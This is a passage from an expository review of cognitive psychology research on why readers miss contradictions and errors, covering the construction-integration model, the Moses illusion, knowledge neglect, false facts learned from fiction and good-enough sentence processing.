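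The students who found the contradiction were probably not deluded about how well they understood the text. Explaining exactly how two sentences conflict requires understanding both, so a student who has just done so can honestly report having understood the text very well. Students rated their understanding of the text as a whole and had no way to say that they had understood it and that it made no sense. The same problem affects the ratings of students who missed the contradiction. A student who followed nine sentences out of ten and misread the last might reasonably choose a 3, yet the scoring counts this as an illusion. The second pilot measured confidence better in this respect, because readers rated how well one particular passage fitted the earlier text.

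The experiment shows that a high rating is poor evidence that a reader has caught the errors, though it doesn't establish that missing a contradiction makes people feel unusually sure of themselves. Students rated their understanding at 3 or 4 in 142 cases, and in 45 of those, nearly a third, they had missed a contradiction they were looking for. For long texts with new information, the figure was 24 out of 40. *Comprehension monitoring strategies for the detection of contradictions in Science texts* reports a similar result for physics texts. Three groups of students of different ages read passages that contradicted either themselves or what the students knew, and the students often misjudged how well they had understood.

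### How one of two statements drops out

In Glenberg's account, the reader fails to bring the two statements together. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), Otero and Kintsch describe how a reader might instead take in both statements and then lose one while making sense of the text. Their participants who missed a contradiction recalled one statement, neither, or a version that explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch reproduced these results with the construction-integration model, a computational model of reading comprehension.

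Kintsch (1988) had introduced the model four years earlier in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension*. The model divides the reading of each stretch of text into two phases, which Richter and Singer illustrate in *Discourse updating* with the sentence "The turtle ate lettuce". In the construction phase, the reader unselectively forms a network of ideas. The network includes the statement itself, generalisations from it (the turtle was feeding), links to the earlier text, and anything else the words bring to mind, whether relevant (turtles eat plants) or irrelevant (turtles walk slowly). In the integration phase, the ideas with the most connections to the others gain strength and the rest fade. The reader carries only a few of the strongest ideas in working memory to the next part of the text.

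Kintsch (2005) describes integration as a process in which ideas that go together strengthen each other and ideas that don't fit the context become inactive. Readers depend on this all the time. In a 1988 example, a lawyer and a judge are talking, and "he" says that he will send the defendant to prison. At first, the network contains both possible speakers. Judges send people to prison and lawyers don't, so the judge gains support, the lawyer's activation falls to zero, and the reader never notices an ambiguity. A statement that contradicts the rest of a text also doesn't fit, so integration can remove it in the same way.

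The calculation gives every idea an activation, a number for how strongly it is present in the reader's mind. Every link between two ideas has a weight, which is positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. An idea can also link to itself, and modellers have used the weight of this link to represent how much emphasis the idea has. At each step, an idea's new activation is the sum of the current activations of all the ideas it links to, including itself, each multiplied by the weight of the link. Negative sums become zero. The modeller then rescales the activations, here so that the largest is 1, and repeats the step until they stop changing.

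The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from Otero and Kintsch's simulation. Let A be the statement that voters' opinions keep changing and B the statement that they are stable. Both start with an activation of 1, and the link between them has a weight of −0.5. Then:

new A = (self-weight of A × A) − (0.5 × B)

new B = (self-weight of B × B) − (0.5 × A)

If both self-weights are 1, each statement's activation falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Rescaling returns both to 1, and the next step gives the same result. The two statements stay equally active, so the reader has both in mind and can notice that they conflict.

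Now suppose the reader gives more importance to A, with a self-weight of 1.5, and leaves B at 1. After one step, A is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and B is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After the second, A is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 and B is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. With B at 0, there is no conflict left to notice. The reader is left with a coherent picture of restless voters and has every reason to feel confident about it.

This network is too simple to show when a reader would succeed. The balance in the first case is like a pencil standing on its point. If B starts at 0.9 instead of 1, it drops out on the third step even with equal self-weights. But statements in a real text are also linked to other ideas. Suppose we add a topic T, the opinions of voters, which supports both statements through links with a weight of 1 and has a self-weight of 1. B's self-weight stays at 1. The equations become:

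new T = T + A + B

new A = T + (self-weight of A × A) − (0.5 × B)

new B = T + B − (0.5 × A)

| Self-weight of A | Final activation of T | Final activation of A | Final activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0 |

With the topic's support, B now survives when A is moderately more important and disappears only when A's self-weight reaches 2.5. This is close to Otero and Kintsch's claim that readers who miss contradictions only exaggerate the normal weighting of important statements. Readers have to give some statements more weight than others to find the point of a text.

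The model explains some kinds of miss better than others. A reader who recalls only one of the two statements matches the last row of the table. A reader who explains the conflict away has probably added an idea that supports both statements, such as a change over time. The model explains less clearly why some readers recall neither statement, since a reader who exaggerates the importance of one should at least remember that one. These readers may have paid little attention or forgotten both statements.

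Another problem with models of this kind is how much the modeller decides in advance. Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2008), in *World Knowledge in Computational Models of Discourse Comprehension*, identify four ways modellers deal with a reader's background knowledge, one of which is to select the relevant pieces ad hoc. Modellers also choose the weights. Kintsch's original paper kept them between −1 and 1, while other modellers have used a range from −3 to 2, or just 0 and 1. (Dividing all the weights in the illustration by three would bring them within Kintsch's limits and leave the rescaled results unchanged.) With this much freedom, a modeller who knows that a reader missed a contradiction can nearly always find weights that make one statement vanish. A stronger test would be to measure beforehand how important each statement seems to a reader, and then predict which contradictions that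 reader will miss and which half of each they will remember.

The original model also has no step in which the reader notices a conflict, so when two contradictory statements both stay active, the researcher has to assume that the reader will notice. Later versions try to add such a step. Richter and Singer note that researchers increasingly treat validation as part of integration. *Text validation*, in which readers overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies they were asked to judge, proposes a separate validation stage that is immediate and effortless.

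## The Moses illusion

Most of the experiments described so far used internal inconsistencies, but readers also miss distortions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and they use the name for any case in which people accept a related wrong term in a question or statement despite knowing the right one.

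The question is one line long, so people are unlikely to forget the beginning before they reach the end. Researchers can also check afterwards whether a person knows that the ark was Noah's. They can then set aside forgetting and ignorance, two common explanations for missed errors, and look for other causes.

### The first experiments

Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From words to meaning*, gave people a set of questions, four of them distorted. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer, and had them read each question aloud before answering. They later tested whether each person knew the correct facts. Those who did still gave illusory answers, such as "two", to 52.3% of the distorted questions.

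Popular accounts often give a higher figure than 52.3%, which is the average for all four questions in the original study. An article in The Conversation reports that 80% of participants failed to notice the error in the Moses question, even though they could later name Noah. If that figure is right and each question counted equally, the average for the other three was about 43%. The Moses question therefore misled an unusually large share of participants, and 80% is too high an estimate for distorted questions in general.

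In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people to judge them true or false. The share of illusory answers fell to 26.5%. Moving the name to the front of the sentence draws attention to it, which may explain the drop. But the task also changed, since people have to consider a whole statement to judge it, whereas they only need to find the missing number to answer a question. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, compared the two tasks directly and found more illusions with questions. She found no significant effect of the wrong word's position in the sentence, which suggests that the change of task mattered more than the change of position.

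The third experiment varied the wrong name. Moses, Adam and Abraham are all Old Testament figures like Noah, and names related in this way produced many illusions. Richard Nixon produced none. Büttner gives an average of 35.8% for the original wrong terms, 33.2% for other terms with a related meaning and 13.5% for terms that only sounded similar. The last figure is misleading, because the rates for the four questions were 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%. (*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* gives 52.3% for this experiment too, which looks like a repetition of the figure from the first one.)

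### Noticing the name and answering anyway

Perhaps people notice the wrong name and answer anyway. In conversation, we generally assume that a question has an answer and that a small slip doesn't matter, so someone who hears "Moses" may reply to the question the speaker meant to ask. On this view, people correct the error silently out of politeness, much as Baker's students did.

Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested whether people notice the wrong name and then choose to overlook it. In the literal task, people had to reject distorted questions by saying "can't say". In the gist task, they had to ignore small errors and answer as if the question were correct. If people normally notice the error and overlook it, the gist task should be at least as hard as the literal one, because it requires them to do both. But people were faster at the gist task, and in the first experiment they got 76% of their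 answers right, compared with 42% to 62% in the literal task.

The comparison isn't conclusive. The literal task may take longer just because people have to check every question, and Speckmann and Unkelbach object in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that the argument assumes people remembered and followed their instructions. The errors in the literal task are more direct evidence. Participants had been told to reject distorted questions, so answering them was no longer polite or helpful, yet they still gave illusory answers to about a third of the distorted questions.

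Skipping over the name or failing to take it in doesn't explain the illusion either. Erickson and Mattson's participants missed the error even though they had just said the name aloud. When Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time, people spent as long on a wrong word they missed as on one they caught.

The other explanation is that people have the right fact in memory but don't retrieve enough of it. To make retrieval easy, Reder and Kusbit had people study the correct facts shortly beforehand. A participant might read that Clark Kent changes into Superman in a phone booth, and later be asked who he becomes when he changes in a toll booth. Studying made people's answers faster and more accurate overall, but it barely helped them notice the distortions. They gave illusory answers to 31% of the questions they had studied for and 35% of the others.

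### How a near match passes

Reder and Cleeremans (1990) proposed instead that people only partially compare a question with what they know. On this account, the reader first turns the words into ideas: a person, an ark, animals, a number of each kind. Together these ideas remind the reader of the story of the flood, to which nearly all of them belong. The reader then compares the features of the question with those of the story, rather than the exact words. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Old Testament, so most features match. If the overall match passes a threshold, the reader accepts that the question is about this story and takes the answer from it, even if some features differ.

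Strict comparison would be a nuisance in daily life, since people mispronounce words, misremember names and describe the same event differently. Reder and Cleeremans suggested modeling people's tolerance of such variation with a kind of artificial neural network that has three layers of connected units. Training adjusts the connections until each input produces the right output. The network can then still produce the right output when part of the input is missing or slightly wrong.

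To illustrate the threshold with invented numbers, suppose the Ark question has five parts, four of which match the story perfectly. Moses shares seven of Noah's ten features, so the overall match is (4 + 0.7) ÷ 5, or 0.94. Nixon shares two, which gives 0.84. With a threshold of 0.9, only Moses passes. If the question included five more correct details, such as the rain and the dove, the match for Nixon would rise to (9 + 0.2) ÷ 10, or 0.92, and he would pass too.

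This simple version makes two predictions. The first, that wrong terms are harder to catch when they are related to the right ones, has good support. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) asked people to judge statements and found that they missed the error in 29% of those with a closely related wrong name and 16% of those with a more distant one. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) found, as the account implies, that similar wrong terms slowed people down when they were looking for errors but sped them up when they only had to answer.

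A training experiment by Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) provides stronger evidence because it created the relatedness instead of relying on existing associations. Before judging the statements, some participants learned word pairs that linked the wrong name to other ideas in the sentence. For the Ark, this would mean learning to say "Moses" in response to "ark". According to Büttner's table, the training raised the share of illusory answers from 17% to 32% for distant names and from 30% to 44% for close ones.

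The evidence is mixed for the second prediction, that more matching details should hide an error better. When Reder and Cleeremans added related terms to the questions, correct answers in the literal task fell from 63% to 34%. Reder and Kusbit found a smaller fall, from 62% to 42%, but the rate of illusory answers, available for only some of their participants, was 33% with or without the added terms. Büttner found no significant effect of sentence length on judgements of statements.

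The amount of detail may matter less than how strongly the situation suggests an answer. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a plane crash, only 26% to 46% pointed out that survivors are alive, depending on the wording, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. A plane crash makes people think of many deaths and what to do with the bodies, and the word "survivors" fits well enough with those thoughts. In one experiment, Hannon and Daneman (2001) varied both how closely the wrong word was related to the correct one and how strongly the context suggested the answer. People detected 53% of distortions when both were strong and 68% when both were weak.

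Hannon and Daneman also measured differences between people, which Baker and Anderson had looked for with planted contradictions but not found. The ability to draw on stored knowledge best predicted how well people noticed wrong words that were closely related to the right ones. Working memory span was the better predictor when the context was strong.

Similar sounds add to the effect of similar meanings. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (Shafto and MacKay, 2000) asked people questions such as what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted these questions, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. The study also used names that resembled the right one in both sound and meaning. For example, Lyndon Johnson can replace Andrew Johnson in a question about the 1868 impeachment, because they share a surname and both became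 president after an assassination. People caught 51% of these double matches, 70% of the names that were similar only in meaning and 91% of unrelated names. Büttner doubts that the Armstrong question depends on sound alone, because both Armstrongs were famous Americans and the surname is correct for the moon landing.

Partial matching explains a good deal, but like the construction-integration model, it lets researchers choose the features and the threshold after seeing the results. The training experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed the strength of the association before observing the effect.

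### Emphasis and the readiness to object

If readers miss the wrong name because they don't look at it closely, emphasising it should help them notice it. Brédart and Modolo (1988) compared statements such as "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" with versions that stressed the number of animals. People missed the wrong name in 9.2% of the statements that stressed it and 34.1% of those that stressed the number. The grammar of the two versions differed, so Brédart and Docquier (1989) kept the wording the same and put one item in underlined capitals. People missed the wrong name 13.5% of the time when it was in capitals and 31.7% of the time when another word was.

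These are large effects, but both results count only the errors that people missed. Capital letters could make people better at telling false statements from true ones, or just more suspicious of all statements. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) argue in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion: Response bias not sensitivity* that they make people more suspicious. In one experiment, people first studied correct statements with the key word in capitals, such as "NOAH took two animals of each kind on the Ark". They then gave fewer illusory answers to distorted questions (24%, against 29% for people who had studied the facts without capitals), but also rejected more undistorted questions. In signal detection terms, their response criterion (c) fell and their sensitivity (d′) didn't rise.

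Emphasis may do a little more than this. In another of their experiments, the question itself showed the wrong word in capitals, and according to Büttner's summary, sensitivity improved somewhat and bias also changed. Making people think about the difference between the two terms also helped. When Kamas and colleagues first asked a question that brought out a feature on which the right and wrong terms differ, illusory answers to the distorted question dropped to 30%, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question. A preliminary question that stressed a similarity made no difference (41%). We should expect this if people compare features, because they are more likely to compare a feature they have just thought about.

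Van Jaarsveld and his colleagues told some participants to judge as accurately as possible whether each question was correctly phrased, however long it took, and told others to be both quick and accurate. The first group missed 18.3% of the distortions and the second missed 32.9%. But the first group also raised more false alarms, so part of the improvement again came from a greater readiness to object.

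### A button for faulty questions, and money for pressing it

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports four experiments with a total of 914 participants. Each participant answered 40 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of them distorted. The options were the illusory answer, another wrong answer, "can't say" and "don't know". The instructions explained that some questions had no answer and that "can't say" was the correct choice for those.

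In the first experiment, 98 students in Germany gave the illusory answer to an average of 9.74 of the 20 distorted questions, or 49%. They chose the other wrong answer only 0.62 times on average, so they weren't guessing. Speckmann and Unkelbach had three worries about this result. The illusory answer always came first in the list, so students might have learned to pick the first option. Some might have confused "can't say" with "don't know". The researchers also had not checked whether the students knew the relevant facts.

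The second experiment, with 200 people online, dealt with all three. The "can't say" option now read "This question can't be answered in this form", and half of the participants saw the options in a new order each time. The order had no significant effect, and people still gave the illusory answer to 54% of the distorted questions. The researchers then tested people's knowledge with open questions, such as who took the animals on the Ark, and people got 73.2% of these right. Lack of knowledge explains very little of the illusion, because leaving out every question on which someone lacked the knowledge reduced the share of illusory answers only to 52%.

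The remaining two experiments offered money. One group of students received 15 cents for each correct answer and lost 15 cents for each wrong one, a second group gained or lost 30 cents per answer, and a third received only a fixed payment. Students who answered "don't know" neither earned nor lost money on that question. The table gives the average number of responses to the 20 distorted questions.

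| Money at stake per question | Illusory answers, Experiment 3 | Illusory answers, Experiment 4 | Illusory answers, both | Correctly rejected, both | "Don't know", both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58 | 8.24 | 8.92 | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| 15 cents | 8.93 | 7.49 | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.28 |
| 30 cents | 8.05 | 7.49 | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.37 |

In Experiment 3, which had 315 students, illusory answers declined as pay rose, and the trend was statistically significant. Experiment 4 repeated the test with 298 students and the clearer wording of the rejection option. The trend was weaker and no longer significant, and raising the stakes from 15 to 30 cents made no difference. When Speckmann and Unkelbach combined the two experiments, the effect was significant but small. They calculate that they paid each participant about four euros to prevent one illusory answer.

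The best-paid group gave 1.14 fewer illusory answers than the unpaid group, 0.62 more "don't know" answers, and only 0.38 more correct rejections. Students with money to lose skipped more questions but hardly became better at recognising the faulty ones.

Sensitivity was also nearly the same for unpaid and best-paid students. In the combined data, the unpaid students rejected about 44% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.06. The best-paid students rejected about 46% and 11%, which gives a d′ of about 1.12. These d′ values are rough calculations from group averages, and they count "don't know" as a failure to reject.

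Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that neither cooperation nor laziness causes the illusion. The paid experiments are the best evidence against cooperation. In the unpaid ones, a student could have noticed "Moses" and still chosen "two" to be helpful, but this would be odd when it cost them 30 cents. The conclusion about laziness needs more caution, because students may well have tried harder for money without knowing what to do differently. Nothing in a question about Moses shows that the name is the part to check. Speckmann (2022), in *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect*, proposes combining incentives with training in how to avoid such errors.

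### Answering twice

A popular explanation of mistakes like these is that quick intuition produces the wrong answer and only slow reflection can correct it. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested this in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* by having 100 American participants answer each question twice. The researchers took their 20 questions, half of them distorted, from Speckmann and Unkelbach's second experiment, favouring questions on facts that most people had known.

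People had five seconds to give their first answer while remembering a pattern of four crosses in a grid, which left them little capacity for reflection. They then saw the question again with no time limit. The researchers excluded trials in which someone ran out of time or misremembered the pattern. People correctly rejected 20.4% of the distorted questions at first and 35.9% on the second attempt. They answered 89% of the undistorted questions correctly at first and 92% on the second attempt, so they generally knew the facts and had enough time to read.

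Reflection helped only a little. When people saw the distorted questions again, they corrected only about one in five of their initial errors. With unlimited time, they still gave the illusory answer to about 55% of the distorted questions, close to the rate in the study that supplied the questions. Answering twice doesn't seem to have made them stick to their first answers, because a separate group that answered only once, without a time limit, was about as accurate overall.

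People also often rejected distorted questions without needing to reflect. In a little over half of the cases that ended in rejection, they had already rejected the question under time pressure. Some people evidently see the problem at once, and those who don't usually don't see it later either. Two further experiments led to the same conclusion. In the third experiment, the researchers also varied how closely the wrong term was related to the right one, and closely related terms tended to produce more errors even in the quick first answers.

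People who gave a wrong answer to a distorted question were also less confident than people answering undistorted questions, even under time pressure. Beucler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these people sensed their error. Partial matching could also explain the lower confidence. "Moses" matches the story slightly less well than "Noah", so a reader might accept the question with slightly less confidence without sensing that anything is wrong.

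### Longer passages and a second error

Trivia questions are unusual reading because they arrive without context and the reader's aim is to answer them. Cook (2000), in *The Moses Illusion in reading comprehension*, looked for the illusion in connected passages in which a later phrase referred back to something mentioned earlier. A passage of this kind might have a girl practise the cello in the first sentence and, some lines later, put down "the cello", "the violin" or "the drum". Reading times suggested that people missed the wrong term more often when it shared many features with the right one, as a violin does with a cello. This held whether the passage stressed the similarities or the differences between the two terms, and also when the grammar drew attention to the earlier term.

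In Cook's passages, the correct term was in the text and not just in the reader's general knowledge. The Moses illusion therefore extends to contradictions within a text, which readers can miss when the two terms are closely related. But Cook inferred detection from reading times, so we can't tell from her results how many readers could have pointed to the wrong word.

In one experiment, Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short factual paragraphs, such as the claim that doctors used rats for bloodletting (they used leeches). Participants found 69% of the errors in subordinate clauses, which present information as incidental, and 78% to 80% of those elsewhere. These rates are far higher than those for most distorted questions. However, participants only had to look for false statements, and rats and leeches are easier to tell apart than Moses and Noah.

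Real documents often contain more than one error, and a reader who stops to correct a misspelling may be less likely to notice that the sentence is about the wrong person. In three studies, Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, added a typing error or left out a word in sentences with a Moses-style distortion. The second error tended to distract people from the distortion. Song and Schwarz (2008) had found fewer illusions when the text was harder to read, which gave some reason to expect that a second error would make readers more careful, but Hsu and Kaiser found no clear evidence that noticing it made people read more deeply.

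## Errors that readers have the knowledge to catch

People who answer "two" to the question about Moses usually have the right name in memory and fail to use it. In *Knowledge Neglect* (2014), the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Sharda Umanath give that name to failures to notice contradictions with stored knowledge. It applies to ordinary prose as well as to trick questions. Someone who knows that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, but reads straight past a mention of Michelangelo's Mona Lisa, is neglecting knowledge. Someone who never knew who painted it has nothing to neglect. (*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* also uses the term for people who go by how easily a statement reads even though they know better.)

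### Separating neglect from ignorance

To distinguish readers who know the relevant fact from those who don't, researchers ask about it directly afterwards, as in the Moses experiments, and count a missed distortion as neglect only if the reader answers correctly. Fazio (2020), in *Fact or Fake?*, reports that students at Duke University who passed such a check had failed to notice the error in 41% of distorted questions.

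A direct question is a much stronger reminder than a name mentioned in passing, so the test measures what people can recall when asked. This suits the purpose, because neglect means failing to think of such knowledge without being asked.

The order of the two tasks is more of a problem. Suppose that 100 people all know the Ark was Noah's, and 50 of them answer "two" to the question about Moses. If 10 of those 50 have picked up "Moses" from the question and repeat it in the knowledge test, the researchers will assume they never knew the right answer and exclude them. That leaves 40 misses among 90 people, or 44%, although the true rate was 50%. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people do pick up errors this way and concluded that the usual analyses probably underestimate the illusion.

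This may have affected the online experiment in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, where leaving out the facts that people later got wrong hardly lowered the rate of illusory answers. People may have known some of those facts when the experiment began.

### Graduate students inside and outside their field

Perhaps people neglect only knowledge they hold weakly. An undergraduate may have learned years ago that the Pacific is the largest ocean and not thought about it since. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, therefore tested people on facts they had probably met many times. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One history question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold). A biology question of the same kind, quoted in The Conversation,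 says that water contains two atoms of helium and asks how many atoms of oxygen it has.

Students who were experts in biology were less likely than those who were experts in history to fall for distorted biology questions, and the pattern reversed for history questions. A difference in general carefulness would not explain this, because the more careful group would have done better in both fields. The students were also less likely to later repeat errors from their own field.

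But the students still missed errors in their own subject, even when Cantor and Marsh printed the wrong words in bold and underlined them, which makes it unlikely that the students had skipped those words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often judge whether something is true by a rule of thumb, without retrieving the fact from memory, and that even experts sometimes do this with facts they know extremely well.

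The advantage could have come from knowing more or from using knowledge better. A historian who doesn't know a biological fact can't catch an error about it, so ignorance may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it if many of the questions were as easy as the one about water, since most historians know that water is H₂O. Better use of knowledge also fits Hannon and Daneman's finding that people who draw well on stored knowledge notice more of the wrong words that are closely related to the right ones.

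As in the question about Moses, the error is outside the part that the reader has to fill in. A biologist who was asked directly whether water contains helium would say no almost immediately.

### When errors are more common

Bottoms and colleagues also varied how common the distorted questions were. People overlooked many of them, but were better at catching them when they were more common.

Signal detection theory predicts this for readers who adjust their threshold to the odds. Take a reader who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible and minds a missed error and a false alarm equally. This reader should object whenever a passage is more likely to be faulty than sound. That depends on the evidence in the passage and also on how many passages are faulty to begin with, so when errors are rare, the evidence has to be stronger. If p is the share of faulty passages, the best threshold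 is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to a reader with a d′ of 1.1, which is close to the estimates for Speckmann and Unkelbach's students.

| Share of passages that are faulty | Best threshold (c) | Errors found | Sound passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 71% | 29% |
| 20% | 1.26 | 24% | 4% |
| 10% | 2.00 | 7% | 0.5% |

When one passage in ten is faulty, the reader in the last row misses 93% of the errors, yet any other threshold would produce more wrong decisions overall. An experiment that counts only hits can therefore make a sensible reader look very poor at catching errors.

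Real readers may not follow the formula. The people in the experiment may also have improved because each error they caught showed them what to look for, which could have raised their sensitivity. Either way, a detection rate from one experiment is a poor guide to a text with a different share of errors. Half of the questions in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* were distorted. Few published texts have an error rate close to that, so ordinary readers have less reason to be suspicious than those participants had and, other things being equal, should miss more errors.

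### False facts picked up from stories

Bottoms and colleagues found that people who missed an error in a distorted question were more likely to repeat it when answering general-knowledge questions later, even if they had known the correct fact beforehand.

Most research on this after-effect uses fiction. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories containing information about the real world and, after a short delay, took a test on what they had learned from them. The Conversation describes a story of this type, about a summer job at a planetarium. The narrator, who has to wear an old space suit, correctly refers to Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon, but also has to recite the false statement that Saturn is the largest planet. Readers later take a trivia test that mixes questions about such statements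 with unrelated ones. More people name Armstrong correctly after reading the true statement, while fewer name Jupiter as the largest planet, and more name Saturn, after reading the false one.

Some people would name Saturn as the largest planet without having read any story, so researchers need a baseline. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, used correct, misleading and neutral references. A neutral version might mention the largest planet without naming it, and any additional "Saturn" answers from readers of the misleading version would then be due to the story. The researchers asked whether readers also draw conclusions from what a story tells them. Someone who believes the claim about Saturn could deduce, for instance, that Jupiter is smaller than Saturn. They found that both correct and incorrect statements affected what people remembered about related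 matters.

*Creating illusions of knowledge* (Fazio, Barber and colleagues, 2013) tested whether knowledge protects readers from errors. People answered general-knowledge questions two weeks before they read stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb", so the stories could not have distorted their answers. According to The Conversation, people were equally likely to adopt an error whether or not it contradicted something they had known two weeks earlier.

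Participants who answered "Franklin" may still have known that the correct answer was Edison. They had just read about Franklin, so his name may have come to mind first. Some may also have given the answer without believing it because they assumed that the test was about the stories, though the unrelated questions made that less plausible.

Readers of fiction make a mistake when they later repeat a character's false claim as fact, but not necessarily when they let it pass in the story, since a character with a summer job can be wrong about Saturn. Dreyer (2013), in a research bulletin on these experiments, suggests that people read fiction uncritically and add what they read to their general knowledge, whether or not it is true. If this happens only with fiction, the after-effect may be weaker for texts that people read critically. However, the results with distorted trivia questions suggest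 that it also happens outside fiction.

### Warnings, extra time and red ink

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tried several ways of making readers more critical. In the first experiment, warning students that the stories contained errors did not reduce the number of false facts they gave later. In the second, Marsh and Fazio warned all the students and wrote the stories at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level. The easier stories should have left readers more attention for checking, but students who read them picked up no fewer errors.

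When Fazio and her colleagues slowed down audio recordings of the stories, listeners gave more of the false facts on the later test, according to The Conversation. The researchers had expected listeners to use the extra time to compare the statements with what they knew. Printing the critical information in red and telling readers to pay particular attention to it had the same effect. *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) attributes the problem to people's failure to monitor for errors. Readers who know which information needs checking may still not check it, and the additional attention may just fix the false statement more firmly in memory.

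Readers picked up fewer false facts when they had to judge the text as they read, either by editing a story and highlighting inaccurate statements or by deciding after each sentence whether it contained an error. Even then, readers in the sentence-by-sentence task caught only about 30% of the errors, though they should have known enough to catch at least 70%. Assuming they caught only errors about facts they knew, they found at most 43% of the errors they could have caught.

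Readers seldom repeated the errors they noticed. In Marsh and Fazio's third experiment, which asked people to report errors during reading, they gave 5% of the errors they had acknowledged as answers on the later test, according to Dreyer. Noticing an error may well protect against repeating it, but this can't fully explain the low figure, because people are most likely to notice errors about the facts they know best and would tend to answer those questions correctly anyway.

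These findings seem to conflict with Fazio's own advice in *Fact or Fake?* to pause and think about whether information is true. She reports that people became much better at identifying false political headlines when they were asked to deliberate about the headlines' accuracy. But the slower recordings only gave listeners more time, without asking them to judge anything. A headline is also a single claim and the obvious thing to evaluate, whereas a story about a planetarium contains many claims and gives the reader something more interesting to follow than their accuracy.

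Refreshing people's knowledge before they read sometimes helps. In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* (Mullet, Umanath and Marsh, 2014), people studied general-knowledge questions with their correct answers either a few minutes or a week before reading misleading stories. In two further experiments, people retrieved the answers from memory instead. Recent study protected people against later repeating the stories' errors, but retrieval did not.

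This result need not contradict Reder and Kusbit's finding that studying the correct facts hardly helped people notice distortions, because the two experiments measured different things. Someone who has just studied "Jupiter" may still read past "Saturn" in the story, then recall "Jupiter" when the test asks for the largest planet. If so, studying would improve people's test answers without helping them notice errors as they read.

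### Whether accepting a near match is a fault

Some researchers who documented these failures don't regard them as a defect. *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep* (Marsh, Cantor and Brashier, 2016) describes false beliefs as side effects of the processes that give people accurate knowledge. Most of what people read and hear is true, so accepting it usually leaves them better informed. Tolerating small slips also makes everyday conversation easier. Checking every statement against memory would take a lot of effort, nearly all of it spent confirming true statements.

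The story experiments support the first part of this argument. Readers' willingness to learn from stories leads some of them to answer "Saturn", but it also helps them remember Armstrong. In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Balota and Roediger found that exposure to relatively well-known true facts improved the later answers of everyone they tested, including people with very mild or mild Alzheimer-type dementia. False facts misled the healthy older adults. Readers who use the shortcut still avoid the grossest errors. They don't accept Nixon on the Ark or finish a story believing that Pluto is the largest planet.

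The Moses experiments that paid for correct answers allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy readers lose by being reluctant to object. The best-paid students rejected about 46% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones, so with equal numbers of each, they would be right about 68% of the time. At the best threshold for their sensitivity, they would have rejected about 71% of the distorted questions and 29% of the sound ones, and been right 71% of the time. Their reluctance therefore led to only three or four extra wrong decisions in a hundred, even with half the questions distorted. This estimate counts "don't know" as accepting the question.

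But the calculation takes readers' sensitivity as given, and the shortcut does harm mainly by reducing that sensitivity. A reader who retrieved the relevant fact every time would reject nearly all the distorted questions about facts they knew and very few of the sound ones.

Evidence is divided on whether missing these errors does lasting harm. People carry errors over into later answers, which is evidence against the claim that near matches are harmless. However, in *Aging and the Moses Illusion* (2014), Umanath, Dolan and Marsh found that older adults fell for distorted questions more often than younger adults but still gave the right name when asked directly. Their lapses seem to have left their knowledge intact.

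The argument from efficiency also assumes that a missed error and a false alarm do about equal harm. If a missed error does nine times as much harm, the best threshold for a text with one faulty passage in ten drops from 2.00 to zero. The reader in the table should then object to 29% of the sound passages to find 71% of the errors. The experiments with warnings suggest that telling people a text contains mistakes isn't enough to make them lower their threshold that far.

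## Good-enough processing of sentences

Readers can miss an error because they misunderstand the sentence itself, even if they compare it with earlier statements and with what they know. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues argue that people often stop working on a sentence once they have a meaning that seems adequate, even if it is incomplete or doesn't fit the grammar. They call this good-enough processing. A reader who has misread a sentence will check the wrong meaning against the rest of the text.

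Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, describe an early demonstration by Fillenbaum. People who read "Don't print that or I won't sue you" paraphrased it as "If you print that, I'll sue you". The sentence literally means "If you print that, I won't sue you", but readers replaced it with the threat they would expect to hear.

### Sentences that readers only half repair

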